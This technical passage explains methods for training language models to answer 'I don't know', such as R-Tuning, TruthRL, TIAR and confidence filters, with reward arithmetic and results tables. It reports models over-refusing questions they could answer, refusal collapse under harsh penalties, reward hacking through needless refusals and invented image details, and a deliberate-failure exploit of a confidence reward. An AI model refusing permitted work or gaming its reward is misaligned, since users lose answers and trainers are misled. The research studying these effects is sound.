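Training a model to refuse can also reduce the number of answerable questions it gets right. On a test set of facts from ParaRel, LLaMA-13B answered only 44% of questions after training with R-Tuning-R, and 87% of those answers were right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered every question and got 67% right. R-Tuning-R therefore reduced wrong answers from 33% to 6% of all questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 67% to 38%.

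The tuned model mostly refused questions that the original model had got wrong. The original model had been right on only about 12% of the refused questions, compared with 79% of those the tuned model answered. Ordinary fine-tuning could teach the model to answer some of the refused questions, but R-Tuning-R had replaced the answers it would have learned from. This is one reason Zhang, Diao and colleagues prefer the main version of R-Tuning, which keeps the true answers.

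R-Tuning decides which questions to label as unsure with an absolute test, whether one answer was correct. Another variant, R-Tuning-U, uses a pool ranking. It samples ten answers to each question and measures how much they disagree, using the entropy

u = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of samples that give a particular answer. Ten identical answers give u = 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the "unsure" label.

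R-Tuning-U doesn't need the true answers to decide which questions are uncertain, and it generally ranked correct answers above wrong ones slightly better than R-Tuning did. But it always labels half of the pool as uncertain, so a model would learn to be sure of half its answers and doubt the other half, whether it knew all of them or none. R-Tuning's absolute test avoids this, although a random guess on a four-option question would earn the label "I am sure" a quarter of the time.

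Wei and colleagues retested the idea with newer models, replacing the reference answer with "I don't know" whenever all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Llama's share of wrong answers fell from 53% to 34% of all questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 32% to 20%. Qwen abstained on 79% of the questions and answered 10% correctly, less than half its original rate.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in other models fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align, a seven-billion-parameter model, declined 90% of the questions it should have, up from 57% before fine-tuning, but it attempted only 43% of answerable questions.

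A fair comparison of two methods must therefore hold the share of questions answered constant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared R-Tuning in this way with a separate program that estimates the model's confidence in each answer and withholds those with the lowest estimates. They used three models and three sets of factual questions. The table shows the average percentage of given answers that were wrong.

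| Method | Wrong answers among those given |
| --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29% |
| Original model, with confidence filter | 25% |
| Model trained only for accuracy, with confidence filter | 21% |

This was the same kind of accuracy training that eliminated abstention in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The models' own confidence signals often became less reliable during this training, particularly in Llama. The filter in the table still worked well because it uses the model's internal activations and Zhang, Wang and colleagues refitted it after training. A developer may therefore be able to train for correct answers and use a filter for abstention, adjusting its strictness without retraining the model. R-Tuning's labels, by contrast, depend on which questions one version of the model could answer, so they become outdated as training changes the model.

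### Avoiding lucky guesses

A correctness filter can also reward guessing directly. If a model guesses at random on a four-option question, at least one of eight samples will be right 90% of the time. Training on the correct samples then teaches the model to answer that question confidently, even though it doesn't know the answer.

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, changed ReST's selection rule to avoid this. Three copies of Gemma2-9B worked together on factual questions. One received the question but had no search tool, so it queried two helpers, one that could search Wikipedia and one that could search medical abstracts. Each helper chose whether to search, then marked its reply as an answer or a hedge (an uncertain answer). The group's reward was a score for how well its final answer matched the true one, minus a small penalty for each search.

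The group made 32 attempts at each question. The selection rule sorted the attempts by their sequence of actions, such as searching and then answering, and calculated the average reward for each sequence. It chose the sequence with the highest average and kept it only if that average exceeded 0.1. The model then trained on the best attempt that followed that sequence.

In a simplified case, suppose 20 of the 32 attempts answer from memory and one is right, while the other 12 search first and nine are right. Ordinary best-of-32 would choose the correct guess from memory because it avoids the search penalty. But answering from memory averages 0.05 and searching averages just under 0.75, so the modified rule trains on an attempt that searched. The rule ranks strategies by their average success and also requires that average to pass an absolute test.

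The rule doesn't directly reward hedging, but hedging can still help the group earn its reward. When the model that asked the helpers received one answer and one hedge, it passed on the answer 80% of the time. A helper that presents a bad guess as an answer can therefore displace a correct reply from the other helper and lose the whole group its reward.

After three rounds, Eisenstein and colleagues tested the helpers on their own. The trained helper searched on 10% to 48% of questions, depending on the test set and search tool, while the original model, given instructions and examples, searched on at least 97%. Searching less helped most when the tool didn't suit the questions. On medical questions, the trained helper with Wikipedia scored 0.54 out of 1 for overlap with the true answers, while the original model scored 0.42. But on one set of obscure facts, searching nearly every time worked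 better, and the original model scored 0.52 to the trained helper's 0.43.

The trained model's choice between answering and hedging also better matched whether it could answer correctly. A method that directly labelled good replies as answers and poor ones as hedges, much as R-Tuning does, did slightly better on this measure. When the model that sent the question could identify which helper had which tool, it could judge replies without relying on the hedges, and the helpers learned to hedge less accurately. This supports the explanation that hedging improved because it helped the group.

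A hedge still contains an answer, so these results don't show whether the model would learn to refuse a question outright. The comparison also lacks a version with ReST's ordinary selection, so the contribution of averaging is unknown. Averaging cannot catch every lucky guess, because if a sequence of actions occurs only once in 32 attempts, its average is that one attempt's reward.

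## Giving "I don't know" its own reward

When only correct answers earn reward, "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, and training tends to eliminate it. TruthRL, a method from Wei and colleagues, uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

In their best-known result, Llama-3.1-8B answered factual questions from the CRAG benchmark using retrieved documents. TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. "Truthfulness", which Wei and colleagues define as the correct share minus the wrong share, rose from 5.3 to 37.2.

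They trained only on CRAG but also tested on three other sets of factual questions. The table shows averages over all four, with retrieved documents. The pass/fail version gives an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO, pass/fail | 52% | 48% | 0% |
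| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39% | 46% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, pass/fail | 48% | 50% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 38% | 15% | 48% |

Compared with pass/fail training, TruthRL lowered Llama's rate of correct answers by 8 points and its rate of wrong answers by 29 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Without retrieved documents, the TruthRL models abstained much more, Llama on nearly half of the questions and Qwen on more than two thirds.

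The TruthRL version of Llama abstained more often on hard questions. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the pass/fail version was wrong on nearly all of them.

### Three groups of eight

TruthRL's reward doesn't depend on how hard a question is, but the model still learns to abstain more on hard ones because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. The table shows the advantages in three groups of eight answers, before any division by the standard deviation.

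| Group | Average reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven wrong, one abstention | −0.875 | none | −0.125 | +0.875 |
| One correct, six wrong, one abstention | −0.625 | +1.625 | −0.375 | +0.625 |
| Six correct, one wrong, one abstention | +0.625 | +0.375 | −1.625 | −0.625 |

An abstention's advantage is the number of wrong answers minus the number of correct ones, divided by eight. TruthRL also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the three abstention advantages to +2.65, +0.90 and −0.90.

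In the first group, GRPO reinforces the least bad answer, as it did with the mistaken verdicts in the CoRPO experiment. This is useful here because the least bad answer is an honest abstention. With pass/fail rewards, all eight answers would score −1 and the model would learn nothing from the group. But the model has to produce an abstention first. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero under TruthRL too.

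In the second group, the model solved the problem once, so it might learn to solve it reliably, but GRPO also reinforces abstaining. The correct answer gets the larger advantage, but if abstention becomes common before correct answers do, the model makes fewer attempts and has less chance to improve.

Wei and colleagues call a group "anti-abstention" if it contains an abstention and at least one correct answer. They found that abstention became rarer in such groups during training. The second group fits this definition even though its abstention has a positive advantage. Presumably most of the groups they observed had more correct answers than wrong ones.

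Other selection rules treat the three groups differently.

| Rule | Seven wrong, one abstention | One correct, six wrong, one abstention | Six correct, one wrong, one abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of eight | Keeps the abstention | Keeps the correct answer | Keeps a correct answer |
| Threshold above 0 | Keeps nothing | Keeps the correct answer | Keeps the six correct answers |
| Threshold of 0 | Keeps the abstention | Keeps the correct answer and the abstention | Keeps the six correct answers and the abstention |
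| GRPO with a correctness floor of 0 | Abstention gets 0 | Abstention gets 0 | Abstention gets −0.625 |

Best-of-eight trains on an abstention only when no answer is correct. This is close to what a trainer would want, although a single lucky guess displaces the abstention. An absolute threshold treats abstentions the same way however hard the question is. It rejects them all if set above 0 and keeps them all if set at 0, even when the model solves the problem six times out of eight.

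With CoRPO's floor, the abstention in the first two groups has an advantage of zero, but it still becomes more likely because the wrong answers lose probability and some of it goes to abstention. If the model's probabilities match the proportions in the group, abstention's raw score rises by 0.875 in the first group and 0.625 in the second, the same amounts as under GRPO.

### When answering pays

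Suppose a wrong answer costs λ and the model has a probability p of being right. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

TruthRL's penalty of 1 puts the break-even point at 50%, while a penalty of 4 puts it at 80% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, note that this is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

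If abstaining earns a reward of a instead of 0, the break-even accuracy becomes (λ + a) / (1 + λ). A trainer can therefore make the model more cautious by raising either the penalty λ or the abstention reward a.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the penalty at 1. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know".

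| Abstention reward | Break-even accuracy | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

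The formula explains much of this. When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, a random guess among four options scores the same on average, and neither model abstained. When the reward is 0, answering is better than abstaining only if the model is right more than 50% of the time. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite was right on 47% of the questions and Qwen on 67.5%. Granite, just below the threshold, stopped answering most questions, while Qwen, well above it, continued.

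A model that could perfectly distinguish the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong would depend less heavily on its average accuracy. Granite could do this to some extent. At an abstention reward of 0, 71% of the answers it still gave were right, but it lost two thirds of its correct answers. Jha and colleagues recommend abstention rewards between about −0.25 and +0.3, but across that range Granite goes from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

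On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained too rarely for the reward to reinforce abstention. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of them, so only about one in 400 groups of eight responses would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning it never abstained, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With an abstention reward of −0.5, this version abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and correct ones from 46% to 35%.

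### A race between accuracy and abstention

The break-even rule treats accuracy as fixed, but training changes it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They ran GRPO for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value.

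| Penalty λ | Break-even accuracy | Problems answered after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.59 | 37% | 97% to 99% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 1% or less |

At a penalty of 2.93, the untrained model would have earned more reward by never answering. It kept answering because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps, and above that level answering earned more than saying "I don't know". At a penalty of 9.38, answering required 90% accuracy to earn more, but accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other. By step 80 at the latest, the training samples contained no answers, and the model could no longer improve. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model's answers improving and "I don't know" replacing them.

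The two models trained at the highest penalty abstained even on problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. By the break-even rule, they should have answered those. At the two lowest penalties, the models answered most of the problems on which they should have abstained. Training apparently changed the models' general willingness to answer much more than it taught them to judge individual problems. The model from the 2.93 run, which used a single seed, showed a little judgement. It abstained on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the rest.

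Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether models recover because their real attempts get better, using logic puzzles in which the model could collect a safe reward by making an unproved claim. In control runs, the reward for a real attempt was random, with the same average as at the start, so better attempts earned nothing extra. They compared nine pairs of runs that started below the break-even point. All nine control runs ended up making the safe claim, while five of the nine ordinary runs recovered. They did not repeat the control for abstention.

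The race also suggests fixing the problem by starting with lenient rewards and tightening them once accuracy has risen. On the harder puzzles, three models that went through a lenient phase ended up giving the honest verdict 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained only on the strict reward. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a low penalty and raise it later, but their work did not test this.

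### How refusal spreads to easy questions

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a model can stop answering questions it knows. One simulation mixes equal numbers of easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. With a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, answering an easy question earns +0.45 on average and answering a hard one earns −3.4. The best policy answers only the easy questions, but a model that answers everything averages −1.48.

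Training therefore strongly discourages answering hard questions and weakly encourages answering easy ones. If the same internal signal influences the decision on every question, the stronger effect dominates at first and the model stops answering either kind. In the simulation, the trained model answered nothing, even when it had a strong signal of which questions were easy and the best policy would have answered 47% of them.

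The model then has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability s, every update to its willingness to answer is multiplied by s(1 − s), which is close to zero when answers are rare. The same factor weakens learning on hard prompts. Che and colleagues prove that it also weakens the pull of the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, which might otherwise bring the answers back.

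The KL penalty is also too small to prevent the collapse. If a model that originally answered each question 88% of the time starts refusing every question, it diverges from its original policy by ln(1/0.12) = 2.1 nats. At the usual coefficients of 0.001 to 0.05, the penalty is between 0.002 and 0.11, while refusing everything yields 1.48 more reward than answering everything. The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so it looks like steady progress to a trainer who watches only the reward curve.

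Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with factual questions. They restricted the first token to either an answer marker or a refusal marker, so they could measure the exact probability that the model would answer. They chose the mix of questions so that always answering would lose reward. On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

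The result was the same with all three random seeds. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and took about 6,000 steps to recover. These results are strong evidence that hard questions caused the refusals on easy ones, at least when the decision depends on a single token.

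GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels out the size of the penalty when answers are rare. Suppose seven of eight replies are abstentions and the eighth is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65, so the break-even accuracy is 50% whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 4.5, the model would learn to answer questions on which it is right only 50% to 82% of the time, which the reward was meant to discourage. Discarding groups in which every reply is an abstention doesn't help, because those groups provided no reward signal anyway.

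TruthRL did not collapse in this way. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty is already 1 and that always answering may not lose reward on its training data. The second reason fits Llama with retrieved documents, which got more CRAG questions right than wrong before training. It fits Qwen without documents less well. After pass/fail training, that model answered nearly every CRAG question and got 35% right, so always answering would lose reward under TruthRL. The TruthRL version still answered about a third of the questions, and 74% of those answers were right. Che and colleagues also tested only a forced choice at the first token, and refusals in the model's own words may behave differently.

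### Refusal as an exploit

If abstaining earns as much as a correct answer, the break-even accuracy is 100% and refusing everything is the best policy. Few trainers would choose such a reward for "I don't know", but a carelessly designed safety reward can have the same effect.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the reply and strongly favoured refusals. Another also compared the reply with keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged which replies exploited the reward, counting needless refusals and other exploits such as invented details of the image.

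| Model size (parameters) | Exploits, form only | Exploits, with answer check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models exploited the reward less, but the form-only reward did damage at every size. Under that reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's replies worse than those from before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% when the reward included the answer check. The problem was worse on questions on the border between harmless and risky, where the smallest model's exploit rate under the form-only reward was 48.1%.

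Refusing a risky request is a different skill from recognising ignorance, so these rates don't apply to "I don't know", but the incentive is the same. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave +5 to one exact refusal phrase and −1 to everything else. If one reply in a group of eight used the phrase, GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65, the same as for the only correct answer to a hard problem.

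### A bonus that follows the group's success rate

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *TIAR* that TruthRL gives an abstention the same reward on easy and hard questions. Their method calculates the success rate p̂ of the non-abstaining attempts in each group and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. The table applies this to the three groups, using GRPO's advantages after division by the standard deviation.

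| Group | Success rate of attempts | Bonus | Abstention's advantage, TruthRL | Abstention's advantage, TIAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven wrong, one abstention | 0 | +1 | +2.65 | +3.65 |
| One correct, six wrong, one abstention | 1/7 | +0.71 | +0.90 | +1.61 |
| Six correct, one wrong, one abstention | 6/7 | −0.71 | −0.90 | −1.61 |

Pan and colleagues add the bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages because changing the reward itself would affect the other answers in the group. In the second group, an abstention reward of 0.71 would raise the average and lower the correct answer's advantage from 2.33 to 1.90. When they tried changing the reward instead, accuracy fell by 0.76 points while the main abstention score improved by only 0.15.

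TIAR's bonus changes sign at a success rate of 50%, which is already TruthRL's break-even point, so it mostly makes GRPO push harder in the direction it was already going. A fixed abstention reward of +0.5 would instead make the model more cautious by moving the break-even point to 75%.

The measured benefit is small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 steps on 656 questions and tested it on the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of them by F1, a score that drops both when a model fails to abstain and when it abstains needlessly. Thirty-one fair coin tosses would give at least 17 heads about 36% of the time, and each method had only one training run. They also claim that TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories of question, but in their table, which shows one dataset per category, TIAR ranks first alone on only one dataset for Llama and two for Qwen3-8B.

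Wei and colleagues also tried another way of adapting the reward to the question. They gave a reward of +1 for abstaining if all 256 answers sampled from the original model were wrong. This lowered average truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that the fixed labels became outdated as the model learned, whereas GRPO always compares the model's current answers.

### Controlling abstention after training

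A trainer can also avoid the collapse by not letting the model abstain during training. Che and colleagues have it answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (outcome − c)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, and the model minimises it on average by reporting its true chance of being right. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold.

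The weight α has to exceed 1. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving a problem. With honest confidence and no bonus for being correct, it earns 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76 on average, but it could earn 1 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 on average, while the deliberate failure still earns 1.

This training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage, the share of questions for which the confidence passed the threshold, from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activations with a simple linear predictor, so the results don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence in words.

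The confidence filter from *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* is even simpler, because it needs only ordinary training for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared it with R-Tuning and also with TruthRL at three abstention rewards, again holding the share of questions answered equal across methods. The table shows averages over the same three models and three question sets.

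| TruthRL's abstention reward | Wrong answers among those given, TruthRL | Wrong answers among those given, accuracy training with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| 0 | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| +0.5 | 28.1% | 26.0% |

The filter had fewer wrong answers in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where it was ahead by 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. The two methods are therefore about equally good on this measure, which is still a weak result for TruthRL because the filter needs no abstention training.

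Zhang and colleagues also looked at what TruthRL had improved. They filtered the untrained models' answers, withholding them when several samples for the same question disagreed in meaning. The untrained models had wrongly answered 84.6% of the questions where the filter withheld an answer and 84.3% of those where TruthRL abstained. TruthRL therefore chose when to abstain no better than the filter did, and its lower error rate came from giving more correct answers.

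The filter's main advantage is that its strictness is easy to adjust. TruthRL needs another training run to change how many questions the model answers, and even that may not work. In Wei and colleagues' tests on CRAG, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to +0.5 increased abstentions from 15% to 34%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same change moved the share of questions answered by less than five percentage points in most settings. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may partly explain the small effect. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is +2.65 whether the abstention reward is −0.5 or +0.5, so the reward matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. On one set of questions, raising the reward from −0.5 to +0.5 even increased the share Llama answered, from 38% to 46%.
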